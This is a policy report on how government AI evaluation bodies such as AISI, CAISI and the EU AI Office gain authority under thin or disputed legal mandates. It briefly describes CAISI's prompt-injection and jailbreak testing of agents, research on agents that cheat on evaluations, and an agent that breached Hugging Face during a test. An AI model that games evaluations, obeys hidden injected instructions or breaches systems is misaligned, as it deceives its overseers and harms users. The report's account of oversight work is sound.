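# Where Government AI Evaluation Bodies Get Their Authority When Their Legal Mandate Is Weak or Disputed

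## The bodies, their mandates and what authority means

An AI evaluation body is a government unit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards and reports what it finds. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States runs a smaller one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. The American centre has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and since then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "CAISI" below means the centre under any of these names. The European Union has its AI Office, and Japan, Singapore and South Korea have their own institutes.

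Most of these bodies cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release. Developers still give them models before launch, and ministers cite their work in parliament. But governments sometimes decide what happens to a model with little regard for their own testers' findings. Explaining both outcomes requires understanding what the bodies do, what their governments have formally asked of them, and what it means for a body to have authority.

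### From receiving a model to reporting a result

In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described memoranda of understanding that let CAISI examine models before and after deployment. Developers also waive their terms of service so that government staff can "jailbreak" a model (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) without breaching a contract.

CAISI uses automated test sets to measure general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. For cyber, chemical and biological risks, it draws on other agencies through a taskforce it chairs, whose members include the National Security Agency and the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. It also tests agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf with access to files and email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding an instruction in a document that the agent will read. To measure that risk, CAISI built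 an imitation of the Google Workspace office suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that uses an evolutionary method to discover and then optimise attacks, and that records how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST's stated reason for building this system is that fixed security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model stands up to an attacker who adapts.

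Somebody still has to judge whether a score from such a test reflects what the model can do. CAISI has published research on agents that cheat on evaluations to score higher, and a model can also score too low because the testers failed to draw out its abilities. A reader who wants to use the result has to rely on someone else's judgement of the score or repeat the work.

The evaluation body gives its results to the developer in confidence, so that the developer can improve its safeguards, and gives other agencies the findings that bear on their own missions. The public may learn something from the body's reports or from the developer's system card, the document in which a company reports a model's capabilities, risks and test results at release. The evaluation does not lead to a licence. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of AISI, ruled out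 designating any system "safe" and disclaimed responsibility for release decisions. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page includes voluntary agreements, evaluations and guidelines, but no power of approval.

### Why governments built them

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the British government started in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It took its present form around the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Michelle Donelan, then the minister responsible, called ChatGPT's release a "Sputnik moment" in her foreword to the founding paper. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI.

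The UK government's 2023 case for AISI was mostly about knowledge. It argued that developers ran most of the serious tests themselves, to no common standard, and that outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as those on weapons, need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. Officials also needed to understand AI to regulate it well. And since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what rival firms tell each other, a public body might serve as a trusted intermediary. None of these reasons requires a power to compel companies. The government wrote that the institute "is not a regulator" and chose not to give it such a power, assuming that companies would cooperate.

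The remit has since changed without an Act of Parliament. The founding paper listed biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy among the early evaluation priorities, along with weapons, cybercrime and loss of control over AI systems. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, by then the responsible minister, announced the change of name from "Safety" to "Security" (Kyle (2025), letter to a select committee chair). Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that bias and freedom of speech would not be central to the institute's work and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. He presented this as what the staff had always focused on. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in its policy database, treats the renaming as a broadening of the mandate. That description fits the work on crime,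 but the mandate narrowed on bias and discrimination.

The OECD also credits AISI as the model for later institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. This overstates AISI's influence on the United States, which announced its own institute in the same week.

### The bodies side by side

| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Parent body | Staff | Budget | Power to compel |
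|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | Ministerial decision, no statute | Cabinet Office, within the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (since July 2026) | Over three times CAISI's (July 2026) | About £66m a year (September 2026) | None |
| CAISI (US) | November 2023 | Executive decision, no statute of its own | NIST, Department of Commerce | Under a third of AISI's (July 2026) | $10m from Congress (fiscal 2026), plus about $5m from a loan | None |
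| EU AI Office | January 2024 | Commission decision; AI Act of 2024 | European Commission | Over 140 planned (May 2024) | – | Yes, over providers of general-purpose models |
| Japan AISI | February 2024 | Government decision | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | – | – | None |
| Singapore AISI | May 2024 | Government designation of an existing centre | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | – | S$50m for the centre (2022) | None |
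| Korea AISI | November 2024 | Government decision; AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | – | – | None of its own |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI since its founding, no longer exists. On 22 July 2026 the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet said that the department's functions were being split among other departments and that AISI was moving to the Cabinet Office. Two days later the government's press release *AI to power change at the heart of government* named AISI's new home as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two statements are consistent because the new office combines the prime minister's staff at No. 10 with the core functions of the Cabinet Office. AISI therefore now answers to the centre of government.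 It sits alongside a new AI Taskforce, whose remit to spread AI through public services and raise growth differs from AISI's work of looking for dangers.

Press comparisons of the British and American budgets disagree. In July 2026, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news outlet Transformer, put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, put CAISI's funding at about one-eighth of AISI's. The ratios differ because the two reports counted CAISI's funding differently, not because it shrank. Transformer counted about $15 million for CAISI, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years. The later report counted only the $10 million from Congress, which had not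 changed for three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, put British funding at about £66 million a year. That is roughly $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, where £120 million equals $161 million. Since $89 million is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million, the July ratio fits well, while one-eighth implies either a British budget nearer £60 million or loose rounding. Neither ratio appears to include the £120 million, which is new money that the British government promised AISI in its October 2026 budget. How much that widens the gap depends on how many years the money has to cover.

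### Power, influence, authority and legitimacy

Money and staff do not settle whether anyone acts on a finding. Four words that everyday speech mixes up are worth separating here.

Power is the ability to get a result whether or not the other side agrees. In 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Both went offline, and the department did not have to persuade Anthropic that the decision was sound.

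Influence is wider, and covers any effect of a body's work on what governments or firms do. Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. When a tester demonstrates a flaw in a safeguard, the developer can reproduce the attack, and it would have the same reason to fix the flaw if a student had demonstrated it. This kind of influence comes from evidence and doesn't require the developer to defer to the institute.

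A body has authority when others act on its judgement because it is that body's judgement, without having to be forced or convinced each time. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a small example from the House of Lords on 16 June 2026. Answering a question on national security, a minister told peers that AISI was among a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, and that this access had helped identify risks in advance. The minister gave no test results, so the answer could reassure only listeners who already took AISI's examination of the models as a reason to worry less.

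Legitimacy is the belief that a body is entitled to its role and performs it properly. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the government recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted or described by ABC News fear that findings could now be softened to suit the technology industry. The tests and testers may be as good as before, but a body can lose trust without making technical mistakes if people doubt whose purposes its results serve.

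An evaluation body can have competence, access or influence without having the others. Transformer reports that CAISI's technical staff are among the strongest in Washington. CAISI also seems to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, and the centre's head reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Yet by Transformer's account, the evaluations had little effect on a decision that a circle of presidential advisers fought out among themselves.

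### Thin mandates and contested ones

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a statute or an executive decision formally gives a body. It is thin when it assigns tasks but few or no powers to compel. Critics in Parliament have noticed that AISI's mandate is thin. In a Commons debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds objected that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. She may be right about what happened, but AISI could not have stopped the release of any model, whatever its analysis had found.

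A mandate is contested when people who can change it dispute its scope, ownership or existence. CAISI's mandate is both thin and contested. Members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of NIST or into another department, such as Energy, War or State, and the executive branch has changed its name, leadership and reporting lines. AISI's mandate has been less disputed. Conservative and Labour governments have both kept the institute, and the dispute in Britain is mainly over whether to give it more powers.

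Thin and contested mandates also have different remedies. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, FedScoop reported. This would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect. But Transformer judged that the bill would let CAISI go on doing what it already does, with more stability and a little more money. Its mandate would be less contested but just as thin. South Korea's institute is already in this position, since the AI Basic Act provides for a safety institute but leaves the enforcement powers with the ministry. The EU AI Office is the only body in the table without a thin mandate, because it can demand information and fine providers.

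### What theorists mean by authority

Discussions of authority usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society* (1922) he defined power as the chance of carrying out one's will even against resistance, and distinguished it from rule that people obey because they regard it as valid. He gave three pure grounds for regarding rule as valid: tradition, the exceptional qualities of a leader (charisma), and legality. Legal-rational authority belongs to an office rather than the person who holds it. People comply because enacted rules created the office and the official stays within them. Weber added that modern bureaucracy rules through knowledge, both trained expertise and the information that accumulates in files. A testing institute in a ministry fits what he said about knowledge better than what he said about legality, because it has plenty of knowledge but few or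 no rules that oblige anyone to comply.

International organisations pose a similar puzzle, because they often shape what states do although they can seldom force them. *Rules for the World* (2004), by Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, argues that such organisations have legal-rational authority simply because they are bureaucracies, which work through impersonal rules and procedures, and that they can draw further authority from three sources. Delegated authority is borrowed from the states that set the organisation its task. Moral authority comes from serving principles that others share, often while claiming to be above politics. Expert authority comes from specialised knowledge. The book also argues that organisations present themselves as merely technical, yet their expertise lets them define what counts as a problem. An institute or its minister does something similar when choosing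 to test AI for weapons and not for bias.

Deborah Avant, Finnemore and Susan Sell extended the scheme in *Who Governs the Globe?* (2010) to companies, campaign groups and others that govern across borders. They treat authority as the ability to induce deference, and distinguish five bases for it: institutional (holding an office in an established structure), delegated, expert, principled, and capacity-based. Capacity-based authority is a useful addition to the scheme. It comes from being seen as able to get the job done, which is different from having expert knowledge. If a developer plans a release next week, a group of excellent scientists who need six months to write a report may have expert authority but very little capacity-based authority.

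In *The Authority of Law* (1979) and *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew a distinction that cuts across these lists, between practical authority (over what to do) and theoretical authority (over what to believe). A practical authority's directive replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise have weighed, rather than adding one more, as an arbitrator's ruling replaces the parties' own views of who is right. A theoretical authority gives people a reason to believe something but leaves them to decide what to do, as a doctor's diagnosis leaves the patient to decide about treatment.

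Raz also proposed a test for when practical authority is justified, the "normal justification thesis". Roughly, you have authority over me if I would better comply with the reasons that already apply to me by following your directives than by working things out alone. The counterpart for belief is that I should take your word if doing so will make me right more often. By this test, the same institute can have strong authority over its own government and weak authority over the developers it tests. A minister with no technical staff will nearly always do better to believe AISI about what a model can do. The company that trained the model may know it better than any government tester, and then it has little reason to defer, except on matters such as weapons where the state holds knowledge the company lacks.

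Evaluation bodies with weak mandates claim authority on what is true about a model, but not the authority to decide what should be done about it. Testing can show that a model gives substantial help to someone planning a cyberattack, but whether to release the model also depends on how much risk is acceptable. A statute or a minister can settle that question, as can a developer that has committed beforehand to delay a release on certain findings. Once it is settled, a finding works almost as an order.

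Five sources can give an evaluation body standing, and they map onto the theories as follows.

| Source | Nearest type in the typologies | In Raz's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legal-rational, institutional; delegated by a legislature | What to do, if the law grants powers; otherwise a secure place from which to inform |
| Executive direction | Delegated by a president, minister or department | As much of either as the superior lends |
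| Access agreements | None; closest to capacity-based | Neither directly; they supply the evidence |
| Expertise | Expert, partly capacity-based | What to believe |
| Acceptance | None | What to believe, at times hardening into what to do |

Statute and executive direction both delegate authority, but they differ in who can withdraw it and how easily. A minister can withdraw authority given by executive direction with a written statement, while withdrawing statutory authority requires the legislature to pass another law.

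Access agreements are a poor fit as a source of authority because a company that lets testers in has not promised to believe them, let alone do what they say. An agreement makes well-founded judgement possible, and being among the few organisations with early access brings some prestige, as the minister's answer in the Lords suggests, but the authority itself has to come from elsewhere.

Moral or principled authority has no separate row in the table. It rests on the bodies' claim to test in the public interest and free of commercial pressure, so it is mostly a matter of legitimacy. People who stop believing that claim may also discount the bodies' expertise.

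Acceptance, the repeated use of a body's assessments by others in their own decisions, is the hardest to classify. It builds over time, which largely resolves the apparent circularity of saying that a body has authority because people rely on it and that they rely on it because it has authority. An official who uses an assessment without bad results has some reason to use the next one. An official elsewhere who sees this also has a reason to use it, even without being able to judge the science. Eventually, a decision-maker who ignores the body's finding may have to explain why.

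## What a statute gives an evaluation body

A statute can give an evaluation body up to seven things: a legal existence, money, tasks, the power to demand information from a developer, the power to demand a model for testing, the power to restrict a release, and the power to fine. Lawmakers can grant any of these without the others. The first three help a body survive and do its work, but they put no pressure on a developer that would rather not take part. Two of the three main proposals in 2026 to write CAISI into American law would grant nothing beyond these three.

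### From a request to a fine in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to granting all seven. The European Commission formally holds the powers, and its AI Office does the work. The powers cover companies that put general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, on the European market. The models behind ChatGPT are an example. These companies have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

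Under the EU AI Act, the heaviest duties on model developers apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The Commission's AI Office therefore learns about large models early, but it does not license them, and developers may launch without its approval.

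If the Office suspects a problem, it usually starts by requesting documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the technical documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request. The Office can also talk to the developer informally beforehand, in what the Act calls a "structured dialogue".

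Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself if the documents leave unclear whether the developer complies, or if the Office wants to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint outside experts to run the tests. AISI and CAISI can do such testing only if developers agree to give them access.

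Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can tell a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. In Raz's terms, a finding about what is true of the model becomes a legal condition for deciding what the developer must do.

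The Act calls these demands "requests", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

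The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it two years later. At that pace, a first fine under the AI Act would come in the second half of 2028. The Commission is more likely to start by requesting information. It has no duty to publish these requests, so the absence of public ones is weak evidence that it has sent none.

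The Office's ability to carry out a demanding evaluation is less certain. The Commission's 2024 plan for over 140 staff covered five units, only one of which deals with AI safety. The others work on regulation, robotics, innovation policy and socially useful AI. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. AISI's annual budget is roughly eight times that. On paper, Article 92 solves the problem of access, but testers still need the skill to draw out what a model can do. A company can also keep a model largely out of the Office's reach for as long as it delays the European launch.

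### What the American bills would let CAISI compel

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the codification bill that has gone furthest. It would establish CAISI inside NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The director would evaluate American and foreign models, measure risks to national and economic security, and support voluntary standards. To get access to models, the director would set up a process for voluntary agreements, which CAISI already has. The bill expressly denies the director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, so CAISI could not compel anyone to cooperate.

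CAISI would mostly gain a better position inside government. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. This is a modest right, but CAISI could have used it during the dispute over Mythos and Fable.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but a separate appropriations law would have to supply the money. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called the sum "insufficient" in committee and proposed $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. He also proposed lifting a limit of 15 on the technical experts CAISI can hire outside the normal federal pay rules. He withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right numbers. The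 House Science Committee then approved the bill by 29 votes to 0. The committee also added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research themselves.

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026. The sponsors' summary in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026) describes voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations, along with test facilities shared with the national laboratories. A developer could still refuse to have its model tested. An earlier version cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, but never became law.

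The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June, goes further. It would require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and, as Cybersecurity Dive explained, to hire a licensed auditor. CAISI would license the auditors, write their conflict-of-interest rules, read their reports, and suspend or revoke their licences. Developers would have 15 days to tell CAISI's director about a critical safety incident, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control. If an audit revealed a violation, CAISI could refer it to the Attorney General, who could sue for up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

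CAISI would therefore gain power over auditors and a right to some information from developers. It still could not demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine itself. It would have much more money, because the draft authorises $100 million a year for three years and lets CAISI charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs. CAISI could spend those fees without a further appropriation, which would partly protect it from budget cuts. The drawback is that part of its income would come from the companies it watches.

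Both House texts also contain a clause that could reduce CAISI's influence. Information that a company gives CAISI may not "be used by any Federal, State, local, or Tribal government to regulate" the related activity. Congress gave companies a similar assurance in a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. If a developer lends CAISI a model and the tests show that it gives substantial help with a biological weapon, a court might have to decide whether the test result counts as the developer's information. If it does, Commerce could not use it to restrict the model. The clause gives companies a good reason to share information, but it does so by making it harder for the government to act on CAISI's findings.

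### Bills that give the power to someone else

The American bills that grant stronger powers mostly bypass CAISI. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed from their June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the auditors and write the rules. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention CAISI.

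The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The biggest developers' licensed auditors would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Secretary within 72 hours, so the duty to report would fall on private firms rather than the government's own testers.

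No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds by any other route. This would limit actions like the one Commerce took against Mythos and Fable under export control law, at least if officials cited an imminent catastrophe as the justification.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, a bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. Before releasing a model, developers would have to give it to the National Security Agency, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review it and could take 30 more. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before launching, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

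An older proposal, unveiled by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill might not cover that breach, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

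Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST, which houses CAISI, lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Otherwise, legislators who want to compel developers have tended to look for an agency that already has secure facilities, cleared staff or enforcement powers, perhaps partly because CAISI is small. If one of these bills passes, CAISI could keep its tasks while another office makes the findings that developers have to obey.

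None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026, and any that fail to pass will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. Her outline would let states keep stricter laws, whereas the original bill would have blocked new state duties in the areas it covers. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte and other House Republicans still hope to pass the summer's AI bill before the handover. The bill it describes, with $100 million a year for CAISI, matches the June draft. The narrower committee bill looks easier to pass in a few weeks than this large and contentious one.

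### Britain's lapsed plan and South Korea's statute

The British government could create AISI without a statute because ministers can generally do what a private person can do, including hire scientists and sign contracts, provided that no law forbids it and Parliament votes the money. This let the government set up the institute within months and later change its remit with a written statement. But ministers cannot impose new duties on a company this way, so compulsory testing would need an Act of Parliament.

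Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In November 2024 Kyle said that he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers. The government then postponed the bill, and the plan for compulsory pre-release testing has lapsed. AISI has continued to receive models without such a law, which weakens the case that it needs one to do its present work but does not show what would happen if a developer refused.

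MPs and peers have continued to press for legislation. By December 2025, more than 100 had backed a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, has twice introduced a bill to create an AI Authority, but the authority would mainly coordinate existing regulators. Resolving Dodds's complaint about Grok would require someone with the power to act on what testers find, and neither proposal quite provides that. In Grok's case, Ofcom, the communications regulator, had that power, and it opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act in January 2026.

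Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act says that the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute, so the law permits the institute but does not require it. The institute's tasks include analysing risks, developing evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating with other countries. Separate provisions require developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks and to submit the results to the minister. The ministry can demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Even the ministry therefore has little financial leverage over a large developer, and the institute's role is only advisory.

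The table compares these arrangements. For the bills, it shows who would hold each power if Congress passed them.

| Body or bill | Existence and tasks in statute | Money in statute | Demand information | Demand a model | Restrict a release | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | No fixed sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Commission |
| AISI (UK) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
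| CAISI now | Only NIST's general tasks | Yearly appropriation | No | No | No | No |
| Korea AISI | Permitted, not required | No fixed sum | Ministry | No | Ministry, after a violation | Ministry, very small |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Yes, for 5 years | $20m a year authorised | No | No | No | No |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Yes | – | No | No | No | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, for 3 years | $100m a year authorised, plus fees | CAISI: incidents and audit reports | No | No | Through the Attorney General |
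| FRONTIER Act | CAISI not covered | – | Under Secretary and auditors | No government testing | Secretary of Commerce | Through the Attorney General |
| American AI Security Act | CAISI not covered | – | National Security Agency | National Security Agency | Conditional on the agency's review | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | CAISI not covered | – | Homeland Security: incidents | No | Homeland Security, after an incident | Yes |

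### When American law is silent

American agencies lack the general freedom to act that British ministers have. *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) arose after the Federal Communications Commission tried to tell state regulators how to treat the depreciation of telephone equipment when they set local rates. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress had left this to the states, and wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power. CAISI can do research, publish guidance and sign agreements because Congress has given NIST tasks of that kind. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, even if the evidence is alarming.

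An agency's reasoning can carry weight in court even where its orders would not. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), employees at a Texas meatpacking plant claimed overtime for nights spent on call to answer fire alarms. The official in charge of federal wage law had published views on when waiting counts as work, but he had no power to decide the case. The Supreme Court said his views did not bind judges but could guide them. Their weight would depend on how thoroughly he had considered the matter, how sound his reasoning was, and whether he had been consistent.

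*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made this older rule more important. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in a dispute over whether herring boats had to pay for government observers, and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still find an agency's view informative, especially when it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. Agencies with formal powers lost some of their advantage in interpreting statutes, an advantage CAISI never had.

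These cases help CAISI only indirectly, because they concern what a law means and CAISI mostly reports what a model can do. Its work would be more likely to reach a court as evidence. If a developer contested an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a careful CAISI evaluation could help the Secretary justify the order, and a contrary evaluation would help the developer. Skidmore's criteria are still a good guide to what would make such a report persuasive. A body that shows its methods and applies them consistently is more useful to a judge than one that keeps its findings private.

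Courts have much less room to review export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules of judicial review. When Commerce used export controls to restrict Mythos and Fable, it had little legal reason to worry that a court would compare its decision with CAISI's evaluations.

### How far codification protects a body

Obernolte argues for codification on grounds of continuity. At a hearing described in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he said it was unhealthy for each administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". A statute should help with this, but how much depends on what it specifies. CAISI's troubles in 2026 are a fairly good test of the bill that the House committee approved.

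The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act as introduced, the Commerce Secretary would appoint a director with relevant experience, but the director would have no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so the April firing would have been just as lawful. The director "may" publish evaluations but need not, so the centre could still lawfully have stopped publishing. The text also does not clearly forbid the White House from asking staff to report to it informally.

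The bill would protect better against other threats. The administration would need Congress's approval to formally rename the centre, abolish it or move it out of NIST. The Secretary would have to send Congress a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and priorities, which would make neglect easier to spot. But the protection would end after five years, or three under the June draft. CAISI's supporters would then need a new majority to extend it, and opponents would know the date in advance.

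A statute can also settle a dispute over an evaluation body's purpose by steering it away from testing. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, supports writing CAISI into law, but he told the same hearing that it should focus on standards, which NIST is "really good at". Some members of Congress mainly want it to test dangerous models. A statute that followed Kratsios's preference would make CAISI more secure but less useful as an evaluation body.

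Even a firm statute does not stop a determined government. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development, which Congress had established in law, and moved its remaining work to the State Department. Congress itself can end a body's funding while leaving its statute in place, as it did with its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. But a statute reliably makes a body harder to close or defund, because opponents have to win a vote, withhold money openly or risk a lawsuit. For a body that both main parties support, such as AISI, codification is partly insurance against losing that support, and CAISI needs that insurance more.

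### Whether compulsion would cost cooperation

The main objection to giving evaluation bodies more power is that developers would then help them less. A good evaluation needs more than a copy of the model. Developers can also provide early versions, versions without safeguards, their own test results, and engineers who explain why something failed. A law can demand some of this, but it is hard to make people volunteer what an outsider would not think to ask for. If a finding could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would have good reason to limit what its engineers say.

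Europe's experience only weakly supports this objection. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to give the AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models. Most of the large developers therefore chose to cooperate when they knew that enforceable duties were coming, although they may have signed because refusing would have made their relationship with the Commission less predictable. We also can infer little from a signature about how candid a company will be once testers find a problem that is expensive to fix.

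Several of the laws and bills separate testing from enforcement to try to avoid the problem. Korea gives research to its institute and enforcement to its ministry. The June draft has CAISI refer violations to the Attorney General. The committee's bill goes furthest, barring governments from using information a company has shared to regulate that company. Each arrangement has a different drawback. Referral still makes testing the first step towards a penalty. A complete bar protects candour, but officials could learn of a danger and be unable to act on the evidence.

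Even with everyone's goodwill, the power to compel evaluations is also limited by the evaluator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a launch, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The American AI Security Act contains a similar exception for late reviews. The exception reasonably protects developers from an indefinite wait, but it also means that Congress could weaken a compulsory review by underfunding the reviewer.

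## Authority lent by presidents and ministers

A president or minister can give an evaluation body authority without passing a law. Once the leader assigns the body a task, agencies and companies cooperate because they take it to speak for the leader. A developer that refuses the body's request is also refusing the leader, who may have other ways to put pressure on it. A leader can assign such tasks quickly and on almost any subject. But the body keeps this authority only while the leader backs it, and the leader can withdraw support without abolishing the body, for example by giving the task to another agency or ignoring the results.

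A testing centre also benefits when the leader has a settled view. When a president's advisers disagree, the centre can gain or lose standing depending on which of them has more influence at the time. CAISI had this problem for most of 2026.

### CAISI under two presidents

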